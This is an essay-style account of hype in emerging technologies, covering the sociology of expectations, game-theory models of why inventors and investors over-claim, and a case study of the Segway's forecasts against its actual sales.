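# Hype in emerging technologies: why promises are inflated and what became of them

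## How expectations help to build a technology, and what counts as hype

Hype is the inflated expectation, voiced by a new technology's makers, their investors and the press, that it will do more, or do it sooner, than anyone yet has good reason to think. People have applied the word to the Segway (a two-wheeled electric scooter), hydrogen cars, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and in ordinary speech it is nearly always a complaint. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers work and how society shapes what they make, start from a more neutral word, "expectation", meaning a statement or shared belief about what a technology will do. Every technology under development has expectations around it and could hardly be developed without them.

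### Why an unfinished technology needs a described future

When a technology is still in the laboratory, buyers cannot try a finished product and investors cannot look at its sales. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compares twelve studies that define emerging technologies and finds that most of them mention an unsettled future. The paper distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes, such as what production will cost or which applications will work, but cannot put reliable probabilities on them. Under ambiguity, even the list is incomplete, because the proposed uses keep changing and different groups want different things from the same invention.

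Developing a technology costs money before the technology is ready to use. Funders have to choose the project over others, engineers have to spend years of their careers on it, and regulators have to decide whether to start writing rules. Future users have to say what they would want from something they have never used. None of them can yet judge the technology by its performance, so they rely on descriptions of what it will do. Brown and Michael (2003) find in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has shown its practical value and its backers must keep attracting investment.

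The usual reference for this idea is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a 2006 editorial by four sociologists, Borup, Brown and colleagues. In passages that Rotolo and colleagues quote, they describe expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities" and as "wishful enactments of a desired future". The second phrase means that someone who describes a future is already doing something to bring it about. Expectations are generative in this sense. They stimulate work that would not otherwise start, steer it towards one design or one measure of success, and coordinate people who may never have met but who plan for the same future.

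Scholars also speak of the constitutive role of expectations, meaning that expectations help to bring a technology about, as well as describe it, by attracting money, people and rules. A weather forecast does not affect the weather, but a forecast about a technology changes that technology's odds of success if funders believe it. The effect has limits, since belief can get an experiment funded but cannot determine its result. Researchers have traced this role in gene therapy, nanotechnology and pharmacogenomics (the matching of drugs to a patient's genes), but only in retrospect and in fields that had already drawn plenty of attention. Such studies can show that a promise attracted money, but they are little help in estimating how often a promise persuades nobody.

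### The promise-requirement cycle

In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente worked out how expectations help to build a technology. He followed expectations through a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the international race for high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Expectation statements, he wrote, "protect and even demand activities".

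In an invented example, three university chemists have made a coating that sheds ice. In a cold chamber, finger-length strips of coated metal have stayed clear through forty freezes. Nobody has tried the coating outdoors. The chemists announce that it could keep power lines free of ice. This is the most general kind of promise, and it is easy to like.

The promise wins resources. A research council awards a three-year grant, a grid company lends a stretch of line for trials, and two engineers join the group. Now the people who have put something in want to know what they will get out. The grid company's staff translate "free of ice" into figures: the coating must last five winters, cost less than a stated sum per kilometre and leave the line's electrical behaviour unchanged. An environmental regulator adds a limit on what may wash off into the soil. The chemists began with an open-ended hope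 and now have a list of targets, which they can abandon only by giving up the grant. (When an industry publishes such a list with dates attached, it has a roadmap.)

After two winters, the coating has worn off the most exposed stretches. The chemists can renew the promise by asking for more time and a tougher binder, or revise it by offering the coating for wind-turbine blades, which crews could recoat every summer. The sponsors can also abandon the promise. A revised promise has a new audience, in this case the turbine makers, who will draw up their own requirements, and the cycle begins again. A gap between promise and performance therefore need not end a project. Sponsors often tolerate one for a while, particularly if an interim result has gone well.

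For the three years between the grant and the verdict, the chemists work in what Van Lente and later writers describe as a protected space. Their sponsors judge them by their milestones and by what the coating might become, and they don't have to compete with the methods that grid companies already use. A coating that failed in its second winter would lose at once on the open market, but inside the protected space the failure counts as a finding the group can use.

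Protection also brings obligations, which are the "demand" half of Van Lente's phrase. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) describes how people who have made bold claims can become locked into delivering on them, while their organisations become reluctant to acknowledge or share unwelcome knowledge. If one of the chemists discovers in the eighth month that the binder cracks in sunlight, they have a reason to keep quiet about it because the original promise was so large.

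### Enactors and selectors

The chemists are enactors, people who develop and promote a technology. The research council and the grid company are selectors, which choose among technologies, as investors and buyers do. An enactor usually has one option and wants it to succeed, while a selector has several and wants to avoid backing the wrong one. But selectors depend on enactors for information, and enactors, who know the technology best, have a reason to promise more than they can show.

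Selectors also influence expectations. Bakker (2011) concluded in *Competing expectations*, a thesis on rival designs for the hydrogen car, that selectors narrow their range of options when general expectations are low. They do this partly because money is short and partly because keeping many options open signals to others that none of them is convincing. Other people therefore treat selectors' choices as evidence of a sort. Once the grid company has lent its line, the next investor will take the coating more seriously, although nobody has learned anything new about how it weathers. Selectors can also become promoters. When the research council has to defend its grant to a finance ministry, its officials promote the coating much as the chemists did.

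### Rival definitions of hype

Rotolo and colleagues define hype in passing as "over-claimed expectation". They attribute it to people who understand that expectations help to build a technology, and who deliberately raise them to get the money and activity that their preferred future needs. By this definition, a claim is hype if it goes beyond its support. Promoters can over-claim how well a technology performs, how large its effects will be, or how far scattered research projects form a single field. The definition includes no threshold for how much claiming is too much.

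In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2020) defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration. A communicator hypes a technology by exaggerating its benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides its risks or invites conclusions that the evidence so far does not warrant. Exaggeration alone is not enough, because nearly every scientific conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, and the public rightly wants to hear what a finding might lead to.

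Intemann's main example is a newspaper story of June 2016 about stem cells for stroke patients. The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and could test only whether the treatment was safe. According to the headline, the experiment had "helped stroke patient walk". The article gave the trial's size and purpose. In it, the lead researcher warned against overselling but also described a seventy-one-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. Six of the eighteen patients had serious adverse effects, including a bleed that the researchers classed as definitely caused by the treatment. Almost nothing in the story was false, but a reader without medical training would have concluded that the treatment worked and was safe. Omissions can produce this kind of hype even when nobody intends to mislead.

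Intemann argues that whether an exaggeration is inappropriate depends on two value judgements, one about the audience and one about the harm an error could do. Experts who read a grant application can discount its enthusiasm, so a sentence that is acceptable there may be hype in a newspaper. The possible harm matters because a speaker needs stronger evidence before sounding confident when an error could be serious. In 2020 several heads of government promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on two non-randomised studies, each with fewer than forty patients. The drug had known side effects, people with lupus who depended on it faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. Intemann calls inappropriate exaggeration of risks "alarmism" rather than hype.

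This account is richer than "over-claimed expectation" but harder to apply, because two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a statement is hype if they weigh the harm of a mistake differently. Intemann accepts this, and criticises studies that try to detect hype by counting how often the press mentions benefits and risks, since a small risk may deserve less space than a large benefit.

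*After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) treats hype as an organised practice, and by now a business, that scholars should study before they condemn it. Specialist firms coach start-ups on how to present their prospects, and other firms earn their money by rating those presentations. Pollock and Williams also explain why early claims often cannot be backed by proof. There may have been no time to collect data, a technology may improve only through use, and its value may depend on how many other people adopt it. They would rather ask whether hype helps a promising technology come to fruition than whether it is true.

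This is a sensible programme for sociologists, and it explains why hype persists even though people complain about it. It is less useful to a funder deciding whether to believe a particular claim, because a claim can be very effective at raising money with almost no evidence to support it.

Other writers include more in the definition of hype. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), a study of quantum computing, defines it as optimistic coverage meant to excite non-experts. This coverage ranges from well-founded prediction through conjecture to the absurd, so some hype is innocuous. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as always benefiting some people and harming others. Bareis and colleagues take the word to suggest a rise in attention and confidence followed by a fall, which the consultancy Gartner draws as its "hype cycle".

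These additions make it harder to learn from cases. If hype ends in a fall by definition, nobody can study how often it leads to disappointment (the loss of attention, trust or funding when promised performance does not arrive), and if it is harmful by definition, nobody can ask whether it ever does good. It is better to leave the outcome open and define hype as over-claimed expectation that spreads and that many actors share. A founder's over-claim to one investor becomes hype only when reporters, rival firms and ministries repeat it and make plans based on it.

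### Judging a claim without hindsight

All this depends on the concept of an over-claim, which is a claim about a technology's present or future performance that goes beyond what the evidence at the time supports. The example of the ice-shedding coating helps to distinguish over-claims from related concepts. In each case below, the chemists are speaking at the start of the project, when they have results from forty freezes in a cold chamber and none from outdoor trials.

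| What the chemists say | What happens | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| "It might last five winters. We have no outdoor data and put the odds at one in three." | It wears off in two winters | An honest forecast that failed |
| "It will end ice damage to power lines within five years." | It wears off in two winters | An over-claim |
| "It has already lasted two winters on a working line." | Any outcome | A lie |
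| "It will end ice damage to power lines within five years." | It does | A bold claim that came true, and still an over-claim |

When two groups of chemists make the same prediction from the same evidence and only one turns out to be right, a commentator who calls that group visionary and the other reckless is judging their luck. The fault in both predictions is their weak support, not their boldness. If the chemists had four winters of good outdoor results that the industry had ignored, their prediction would be just as bold but far better supported.

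A lie differs from other over-claiming in that the speaker knows the claim is false. The chemists who invent a two-winter trial know that it never took place, while others who over-claim may be sincere. Lies are easiest to establish when they concern the present, because a statement about what a device does today is already true or false. Intemann therefore counts the blood-testing company Theranos as a case of fraud, since it fabricated claims about what its technology could already do.

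To judge a claim fairly, one has to go back to the day it was made. The first step is to establish what the speaker said would happen, by what date and with what certainty, and what an ordinary listener would have understood from it, including from what was left out. The next is to collect the evidence the speaker had, or could easily have obtained, and ask whether it justified that much confidence, given who was listening and how much a mistake would harm them. The eventual result should be left out of this judgment, especially because expectations can help produce it. If the coating succeeds, that may be partly because the over-claim attracted money for the research. This would be an argument that the over-claim did some good, but it would not show that the chemists had grounds for it.

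This test of confidence against evidence works even at the outset, when, as Pollock and Williams point out, there is hardly any proof, because a speaker can always express less confidence. The chemists with the one-in-three forecast pass the test, although they have no more data than the others.

A harder problem is that enactors keep much of the evidence private. A reporter who repeats the invented two-winter trial in good faith is less at fault than the chemists who made the claim, and should be judged by what an outsider could have checked. Laboratory notebooks and internal messages that surface years later can still count as evidence against the chemists if they show what the chemists knew at the time.

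## Why it pays to promise too much

Enactors who hold most of the evidence can easily over-claim. According to Rotolo and colleagues, they also have a reason to, because raised expectations bring in money and activity.

### The argument taken apart

The argument is that people gain by raising expectations when they prefer one technological future to the alternatives and need money and work that others control to bring it about. It assumes that what people expect of a technology affects whether anyone builds it, and that those who prefer that future know it does.

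It does not yet follow that they gain by over-claiming, since the chemists with the ice-shedding coating could also raise expectations by running a good outdoor trial. The argument needs two more premises, which Rotolo and colleagues leave unstated. Making a claim must take less effort than gathering the evidence for it, and listeners must be unable to tell a supported claim from an unsupported one until they have committed their money. Both usually hold while a technology is in the laboratory. An outdoor trial takes two winters, while a claim about power lines takes a minute to write. Rotolo and colleagues add that over-claims especially concern a technology's impact, which makes sense because impact is the last thing anyone can check.

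The incentive is stronger for some technologies than for others. Joly (2010) argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that promises matter most when a technology needs large sums, new regulations and new kinds of user, because its backers then have to convince several audiences at once. Hydrogen cars, which need their own filling stations, are an extreme case. Backers also have to beat the existing technology, which tempts them to exaggerate its weaknesses. In the 1980s, molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left.

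Many researchers don't exaggerate even when they have an incentive to, and those who do may be thinking more of their careers than of any technology. But if funders pick the boldest claims, scrupulous researchers lose their funding and the field fills up with people who promised more, whatever their motives.

The four worked examples below use invented figures to explore how strong the incentive to over-claim is and what would weaken it. They show which assumptions the argument depends on, but not how often anyone over-claims.

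### Illustration: a race for one grant

Suppose the chemists have a rival team whose coating is just as good. A funder gives a prize of 10 to the team that makes the higher claim, or splits it between them if the claims are equal. A team that inflates its claim loses 2 later, whether or not it won, through awkward progress reports and damaged trust.

| | Rival is honest | Rival inflates |
|---|---|---|
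| Chemists are honest | 5 each | Chemists 0, rival 8 |
| Chemists inflate | Chemists 8, rival 0 | 3 each |

If the rival is honest, the chemists earn 8 by inflating and 5 by being honest. If the rival inflates, they earn 3 by inflating and nothing by being honest. They are better off inflating in either case, and so is the rival. Both teams therefore inflate and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The funder gains nothing either, since the same two teams share the prize in the same proportions as if both had been honest.

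Inflating brings in an extra 5 whatever the other team does, because it turns half the prize into the whole prize, or nothing into half. It therefore pays only if the later cost is less than 5. At a cost of 6, a lone inflater would end up with 4, less than the 5 it would get by staying honest. If its rival inflated too, it would end up with −1, so it would do better to stay honest and get nothing.

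Since the threshold is half the prize, doubling the prize doubles the penalty needed to keep teams honest. Deterrence also depends on the penalty a team expects, which may be much lower than the official one. A penalty of 8 sounds sufficient, but if there is only an even chance that anyone will impose it, the expected penalty is 4 and teams still gain by inflating their promises.

With ten equal teams and the original cost of 2, only four or five teams will inflate their promises. If all ten did, each would get a tenth of the prize, which is only 1. Four inflaters would get 2.5 each and keep 0.5 after paying the cost, while five would just break even. The honest teams get nothing. Competition can therefore use up nearly all of the prize's value even though at least half the teams never exaggerate.

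### Illustration: a claim that improves its own odds

In the race, a claim affects who gets the money but not whether the technology works. But suppose funding raises a project's chance of success from 10% to 30%. A funder would put in 4 and get back 10 if the project succeeded, so the funder needs to believe that the chance is at least 40%. A founder who truthfully says 30% gets no money, and the chance stays at 10%, while one who says 50% gets the money, which raises the chance to 30%.

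The founder's claim of 50% was false before the funder believed it and is still false afterwards, but it has tripled the project's odds. This resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, for which Joly recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that collapses because people predict its collapse. Belief made Merton's prophecy entirely true, whereas it raises the project's odds only part of the way to the founder's 50%.

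The funder, who expected to make 1, loses 1 on average. Whether society loses too depends on what success would be worth to everyone, including the funder. If it would be worth 30, the extra 20 percentage points are worth 6, and society has spent 4 to get them. If it would be worth only 15, they are worth 3, and the over-claim has wasted money. The founder gains in both cases, so has the same reason to say 50%.

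Joly gives reasons to think that early support often improves a technology's prospects. Engineers learn from its use, costs fall as production grows, other firms make products that work with it, and each new user may make it more valuable to the rest. The same process also does harm that the arithmetic above leaves out, because options without early support tend to be abandoned. Joly's example is agricultural research, where work on genetically modified plants shut out ecological methods of farming that might have brought wide benefits. When a well-funded technology succeeds, its promoters can cite that success even though nobody can show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

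### Illustration: disappointment without exaggeration

Funders can also be disappointed when everyone has been honest. Suppose ten teams each estimate the value of their own project, and every project will in fact be worth 100. The estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 20, so about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 131 on average, but a funder who picks that project will get one worth 100. (The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, and 1.54 × 20 is about 31.)

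James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Whoever chooses the highest estimate is partly selecting for upward error. The overestimate grows with more candidates or weaker evidence. With a hundred projects, the winning estimate would average about 150, and with ten projects and a standard error of 40, it would average about 162. Emerging technologies tend to have both many proposals and little data on any of them.

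The remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what similar projects have delivered, and to adjust it more when the evidence is weak. If the true values of projects averaged 100 and varied as widely as the errors in the estimates, a funder should treat an estimate of 130 as 115.

Repeated disappointment among funders is therefore weak evidence that anyone over-claimed. The ten teams did nothing wrong if each gave its best estimate and margin of error. The funder over-claims when it announces that the chosen project will be worth 131, because it knows the other nine estimates and should have allowed for them. Journalists make the same mistake when they search a field for its most striking forecast and print it without the others.

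### Illustration: listeners who discount

The funders described so far have been rather naive. Experienced selectors expect inflated promises and discount them, which one might hope would solve the problem.

Suppose selectors cut every claim by a third. A team that claims 15 for a project worth 10 then deceives nobody, because selectors read the claim as 10. But they undervalue an honest claim of 10, reading it as 6.7, so the honest team loses to a rival that claims 10.5 for a project worth only 7.

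Jeremy Stein analysed a similar trap in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, the managers of a listed company can raise this year's earnings at the expense of later years. Investors know this and mark the figures down, so the company sacrifices later earnings without fooling anyone. The managers do it anyway, because investors would mark down an honest figure too. Economists call this signal-jamming.

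Discounting protects selectors from paying too much, but enactors still have reason to promise more than their rivals, because cutting every claim by a third leaves the highest claim the highest. Discounting also works badly when a claim reaches several audiences. A grant panel may know to read 15 as 10, while a patient or a small investor takes 15 at face value. Enactors also sometimes tell different audiences different things. Joly describes promoters who present a technology as radically new to investors and patent offices, and as nothing unusual to people who worry about its safety.

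Evidence that selectors can check can remove the reasons for inflating and discounting claims. If the chemists had outdoor records from four winters, they would have no reason to inflate their claim, and a grid company would have no reason to cut it by a third. Discounting thus makes proof more valuable to teams that have it. It does the most harm to honest teams whose technology is too new to have been proven.

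### Who gains besides the inventors

Many selectors also profit from large promises, although they are the victims in the models. Venture capitalists, who use other people's money to buy stakes in young private companies, are the clearest case. Birch (2022), in *Reflexive expectations in innovation financing*, interviewed 25 investors, brokers and other people who finance the life sciences in Britain, Canada and the European Union. Many brought up "stories" without prompting. They knew that a story about a company's future affects what others will pay for the company, and they wrote, tested and revised such stories with that in mind. Birch calls these reflexive expectations, which people build and act on while knowing the effects that expectations have.

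This finding supports the premise that the people developing a technology understand how expectations help shape it, and extends that premise to investors. It also suggests that hype can work on people who don't believe it. An investor who thinks a stake in a company is worth 10 but expects to sell it for 15 has equally good reason to buy it and to help spread the story.

The way a fund works adds to this pressure. Managers typically charge 2% of the committed money each year for ten years. After this and other costs, about 75% is left to invest, so the investments have to grow by a third just to return what the backers put in. The managers usually keep a fifth of any gains beyond that, which they collect only at the "exit", when they sell the stake to another company or on the stock market. One of Birch's interviewees said you have to "start with what you want at the end" and work backwards.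 Elder-Vass (2021), in *Assets need audiences*, likewise argues that venture capitalists put much of their effort into building a story about a company's value and recruiting investors who will accept it.

Returns on start-ups are also very uneven. Birch cites the investment firm Horsley Bridge, which had money in some 7,000 start-ups between 1985 and 2014 and made 60% of its returns on 5% of the capital. A fund that depends on a few enormous successes has little reason to back a founder who honestly forecasts a solid, modest business.

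Brokers who raise money for companies also have a stake, because they earn nothing if the deal fails. Two of them told Birch about raising between £10 million and £20 million for one company. They approached about 90 investors, held 30 to 35 meetings and persuaded 15 to invest. For one company, a broker recalled about eight rehearsals, where the sales team checked that the presenters had "dumbed down enough" for non-specialist investors. An investor remarked that a cure for cancer makes a good pitch, but a faster way of sending data to storage systems does not. That investor's firm got about three-quarters of its money from the British government, so the appeal of a story can affect public spending as well.

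Birch's interviews show that people whose income depends on a company's valuation help to write its promises. They cannot show that more exaggerated promises raise more money, because nobody compared the promises with the amounts raised.

The entrepreneur Steve Polsky launched the start-up Juvo in 2014 to serve people with little access to banks. Juvo planned to apply machine learning to records of how these people topped up their prepaid phones, to give them a financial identity that lenders could use. The company projected that such identities could add $250 billion to the world's economic output. Many other start-ups were making similarly large promises, and Juvo had trouble standing out.

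Juvo had particular trouble with industry analysts, whose firms rate technology suppliers and advise companies on what to buy. Analysts sort products into categories, and Juvo did not fit any of them. It could have been called a credit-scoring company, a supplier of financial software or a phone-data business. Juvo hired specialists in "analyst relations", who coach companies on how to present themselves to analysts, and together they invented a category called Financial Identity as a Service. Analysts endorsed it as a credible emerging market. An article in *Forbes* soon followed, and large financial companies, including Mastercard, began helping to build the market.

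For this to happen, Juvo's promise had to take a form that other people could use, but it did not have to get any bigger. The analysts got a new category to cover, the coaches got a client, the magazine got a story and the large companies got an early position in a possible market. None of them had to believe in the $250 billion. But a single success cannot show how much of the interest was due to the new label and how much to the product, or how many invented categories fail.

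More than a thousand analyst firms share a market of about $10 billion, over half of which goes to Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and an estimated 10,000 people work at least part-time in analyst relations. Analysts earn most of their money from buyers who want help judging suppliers' claims, so they profit from a confusing market even when they criticise individual companies. *Surfing the Hype Wave* (Alvial Palavicino and Konrad, 2015) found a similar double role among consultants who covered 3D printing and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. They criticised over-promising while keeping expectations high, both for the technologies and for their own expertise.

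### What holds claims down

Analysts do restrain claims, much as the later penalty does in the race between two teams. A start-up that wants to keep their interest has to brief them every few months for years. One analyst described being easy-going in the first couple of meetings and much more demanding by the third. Analysts can also check what they hear, because a start-up's customers are often their own clients. When a company with 50 employees told an analyst that it had 500 customers, the analyst knew which clients to ask about the claim.

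Founders often give analysts the same pitch that worked on investors, which makes the analysts suspicious. Coaches therefore warn founders against phrases such as "game changer", "best in class" and "we have no competitors", which experienced analysts treat as signs of naivety or lack of substance. This advice probably improves founders' language more than their claims, since they may still forecast the same sales.

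One episode suggests that the penalty for exaggerating can be mild. A software company claimed a strategic partnership with a technology giant, which helped it win a place in an influential ranking. The analysts then asked the giant's staff about the company, and nobody had heard of it. The chief executive spent the next three or four months building up the relationship and reported at a later briefing that the two companies would soon present together. The analysts were satisfied and dropped the matter. By then the claim was largely true, and the exaggeration had brought the company only some embarrassment and a few months' work, which it might have had to do anyway.

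Investors push back as well. *Stories under scrutiny* (Clarke and Llewellyn, 2026) treats a pitch as an exchange in which investors challenge the story and the two sides negotiate it, rejecting the usual view of a scripted performance that investors judge. Birch's interviewees describe the same thing. An accountant told founders to "prove your story", and the staff of a government-supported incubator made them replace fantastic market sizes with the market they could reach. Expert buyers may also discourage exaggeration, since most venture capitalists expect to sell to another company in the industry, which will know the technology well. A broker told Birch that such buyers pay more than general investors because they know more. If that is generally right, a story that fools only outsiders is worth less, and a fund has a reason to back companies that can survive an expert's inspection.

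Concern for reputation restrains inflated claims less when others share the damage. Suppose an inflated claim in the two-team race does 8 of harm, but half of it falls on the rival because funders lose faith in all ice-shedding coatings. The inflater then bears only 4 and goes ahead. Something similar happened in medicine. Joly recounts that the failure of gene therapy led critics and public authorities to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. He also objects that Gartner's hype cycle makes disillusionment look like a natural stage, so that nobody has to answer for the promises that led to it. Prosecutors can impose a much heavier penalty when a founder lies about what a device already does, as at Theranos, but most inflated claims are about the future.

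Hype that wins support for a venture can also restrict it later. Logue and Grimes (2022), in *Living up to the hype*, followed three new ventures in impact investing, which seeks social benefits along with financial returns. Hype about the new market helped the ventures win early support, but it also fixed supporters' expectations of what sort of organisation each would be and how soon it would produce results. Logue and Grimes describe hype as a resource in the short term but a risk in the long term. According to the Academy of Management's (2022) summary of the paper, the more closely founders tie themselves to hype, the less freedom they may have to change course when the market changes. This can be serious for a young company, because its first plan is often wrong.

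Founders can sometimes regain lost credibility. Garud, Schildt and Lant (2014), in *Entrepreneurial storytelling, future expectations, and the paradox of legitimacy*, consider how ventures might do so by revising their stories. Three ventures and a theoretical argument are not enough to show how often the long-term harm exceeds the early gain. Either way, founders have an incentive to over-claim, because support comes before any loss of credibility and a venture that never gets support has no reputation to lose.

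The reward for a grand story also depends on what else a company can show investors. *Two hearts that beat as one* (2026), a study of how start-ups raise money, suggests that ventures refining existing products may do better simply by stressing evidence that customers want those products. A company with a new technology cannot easily do the same because it has no such customers yet.

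## The Segway, 2001 to 2020

The Segway was an electric vehicle that carried one standing rider on two wheels set side by side. The American inventor Dean Kamen unveiled it in December 2001, after newspapers and websites had spent eleven months guessing what it was. Production ended in 2020. The case is useful because the machine worked and nearly everyone who rode one enjoyed it. The failed predictions were mostly about how many people would buy it and how it would change cities.

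### A machine that balances itself

Kamen had made his fortune from medical devices, including a drug infusion pump. In the early 1990s, engineers at his company DEKA, in Manchester, New Hampshire, were developing a wheelchair that could climb stairs and balance on two wheels. One prototype was a sort of coffee table on two wheels that stayed level under an uneven load, according to Slate's *This Is Going to Change the World* (2021) by Dan Kois, a former literary agent who had a part in the story. An engineer jumped onto the table and found he could drive it around the laboratory by leaning. The team had nicknamed the wheelchair Fred, after Fred Astaire, so they called the new machine Ginger.

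A Segway rider stood over a single axle and, like a broom balanced on an open hand, stayed upright only if the support underneath kept moving. When the rider leaned forward, the platform started to tip. Gyroscopes and tilt sensors detected this, and a computer drove the wheels forward to bring them back under the rider's weight. The machine kept rolling as long as the rider kept leaning. Leaning back slowed it and then reversed it. According to IT World Canada's summary of the launch press release, the sensors checked the rider's centre of gravity about 100 times a second. The machine had no throttle or brake, and on early models the rider steered by twisting a handgrip.

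A Segway that loses power drops its rider, so DEKA's engineers, who were used to medical equipment, duplicated the important parts, including the motors and batteries. This made the Segway reliable, but also heavy and expensive.

### Money and secrecy

In 1995 Kamen sold the wheelchair to Johnson & Johnson but kept Ginger, which he wanted to manufacture himself. By 2000 he was spending half a million dollars of his own money on it every month. He had raised about $30 million and needed more. John Doerr, a venture capitalist at Kleiner Perkins and an early investor in Amazon, flew to Manchester, rode the machine and soon pressed Kamen to let him invest. Kleiner Perkins and an arm of the bank Credit Suisse each put in $38 million, and other investors added $12 million, for a total of $88 million. These figures come from the journalist Steve Kemper's book *Code Name Ginger*, as reported in the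 Taipei Times (2003).

Kleiner Perkins paid $38 million for about 7.5% of the company, which valued it at roughly $500 million before it had sold any machines. Doerr expected the company to be worth $5 billion five years after the launch. Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, wanted to invest $60 million, but Kamen turned him down to avoid giving up that much control.

Kamen feared that Honda or Ford would copy the machine, so he told almost nobody about it. Recruits had to accept jobs at DEKA without knowing what they would be building. The marketing staff could not do market research because they could not tell potential customers what the product was. As a result, the company had plenty of evidence that the machine worked but hardly any that people would pay for it. In December 2000, one of Doerr's associates asked the managers for their "value proposition", meaning the reason anyone should buy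 a Segway rather than something that already existed. They had no credible answer, according to The Space Review's *Of Segways and space*, which takes the episode from Kemper.

Kamen instead put investors, recruits and possible partners on the machine, waited for them to grin, and trotted alongside while he talked about people "Gingering" to work. Their grins were good evidence that the machine was easy and fun to use. But the riders were the inventor's guests, riding free for a few minutes, and had not chosen the machine over a bicycle or bought it with their own savings.

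### The leak of January 2001

Kamen thought Ginger so important that in 1999 he offered to pay Kemper to write a book about it. Kemper refused the money but agreed to write the book if he had full access and control of the text. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so he and his agent, Kois, could not reveal the invention in their proposal to publishers. They relied instead on what famous people had said about it and on made-up emails in which Kois played the doubter and Kemper reassured him that people would one day talk about Kamen as they had once talked about Henry Ford. Kemper later called this "smoke and mirrors". Harvard Business School Press paid $250,000 for the book, then titled *IT*, without knowing what the invention was.

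Kois then sent the proposal to scouts who look for books on behalf of foreign publishers, not realising that scouts routinely pass such material around. On 9 January 2001 the news website Inside.com published a story about it. Within days the *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC had picked it up, and IT was the fourth most popular search of the week on Lycos, then a major search engine. A message board that two brothers set up for trading theories received 100,000 hits in its first 24 hours. People guessed that IT was a hovercraft or an antigravity device. A journalist who read Kamen's patents worked out that it was a scooter, but wrongly thought it was powered by hydrogen. One of the patent applications had a drawing of a woman riding the machine. The answer was more or less public by February, but many people preferred the other theories.

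People heard praise from celebrities instead of a description of the invention, and the praise seems to have grown as people repeated it. In the proposal, Jobs said it would be "as significant as the personal computer". Inside.com ran a headline with the words "Touted as Bigger Than the Internet or PC". According to Kemper's book, Doerr said in 2000 that the difference it would make was "as big as the Internet". By the launch, Time reported him saying that it was maybe bigger. Bob Metcalfe, a well-known figure in the computer industry, said on television that he had seen IT and that it was bigger than the internet, but Kamen told Kemper that he had never shown Metcalfe the machine.

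Jobs and Doerr had at least ridden the Segway, but Doerr had invested in the company, Jobs wanted to invest, and neither was an expert on urban transport. The public also heard only Jobs's favourable opinions. At a meeting near San Francisco airport in the autumn of 2000, he had told Kamen's team, in very crude terms, that the machine looked bad and that they should have hired real designers.

Celebrity endorsements usually do little harm because customers can look at the product. Kamen kept his secret, so people could judge it only by the standing of those who had seen it, and were free to imagine whatever would justify such praise. Secrecy at Theranos hid a device that did not work. The Segway worked, but secrecy raised expectations of it and kept the company from correcting them. When the story broke, Kamen could say that people were exaggerating but could not describe the machine.

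Some of the people around him were less worried. One investor had twice told Kemper that what the project needed was "a sexy leak".

### Promise and performance

Kamen unveiled the Segway on 3 December 2001 on the television programme *Good Morning America*, where the presenter Diane Sawyer said, "That can't be it." Time, whose reporter had spent three months with the team, put the machine on its cover and printed most of the forecasts by which people later judged it. The company rarely published sales figures, so this account of the outcomes relies on several sources. In 2004, The New Atlantis' *America at 10 M.P.H* gave the first year's sales. The Henry Ford's *2002 Segway Human Transporter* is a museum record of an early model, and IEEE Spectrum reported total sales for the two decades after the launch.

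| | Expected in December 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A factory able to make 40,000 a month by the end of 2002 | About 6,000 made by September 2003 |
| Revenue | The fastest company in history to reach $1 billion in sales | About $30 million in the first year |
| Consumer price | About $3,000 | $5,000 when sales to the public began in late 2002 |
| Range on one charge | About 17 miles on level ground | 8 to 12 miles |
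| Weight | 65 or 80 pounds, depending on the model | 83 pounds |
| Institutional buyers | The Postal Service, the National Parks Service, General Electric and Amazon to go first | Many small trials, and no large partnership with the Postal Service or Disney |
| Total sales | Millions of riders in city centres, in Kamen's vision | About 140,000 by 2020 |

The factory could have made all 140,000 machines in three and a half months at its planned rate. Sales from 2002 to 2020 averaged about 650 a month, less than 2% of that rate.

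This comparison is a little unfair, because a factory's capacity is not a sales forecast, and Slate gives a lower planned output of 6,000 a week. The company's internal forecasts are a better test. According to The New Atlantis, officials thought they might sell 100,000 machines in the first year, and the financial director projected sales of $350 million in 2002, with a substantial profit. The company sold about 6,000 machines for about $30 million, 6% of the forecast number and 9% of the forecast revenue. At the first-year rate its managers had expected, it would have reached its lifetime sales total in about seventeen months.

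Doerr's forecast also fails on a generous reading. At $5,000 each, $1 billion in sales means 200,000 machines, and 140,000 machines would have brought in $700 million. Unless the average price over two decades was above $7,100, the original Segway never earned $1 billion at all. (The Taipei Times also has Doerr predicting $500 billion in profits within three to five years of the start of sales. This is almost certainly a slip, since Time put the entire transport industry that the company hoped to enter at a little over $300 billion.)

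About a year after the launch, *Wired* reported that the factory was making ten Segways a week, a figure that Slate repeats. That must have been a low point, because the company made 6,000 machines between April 2002, when production began, and September 2003, when it recalled them for a software fault. This is an average of about 80 a week, which was still less than 1% of the factory's planned capacity.

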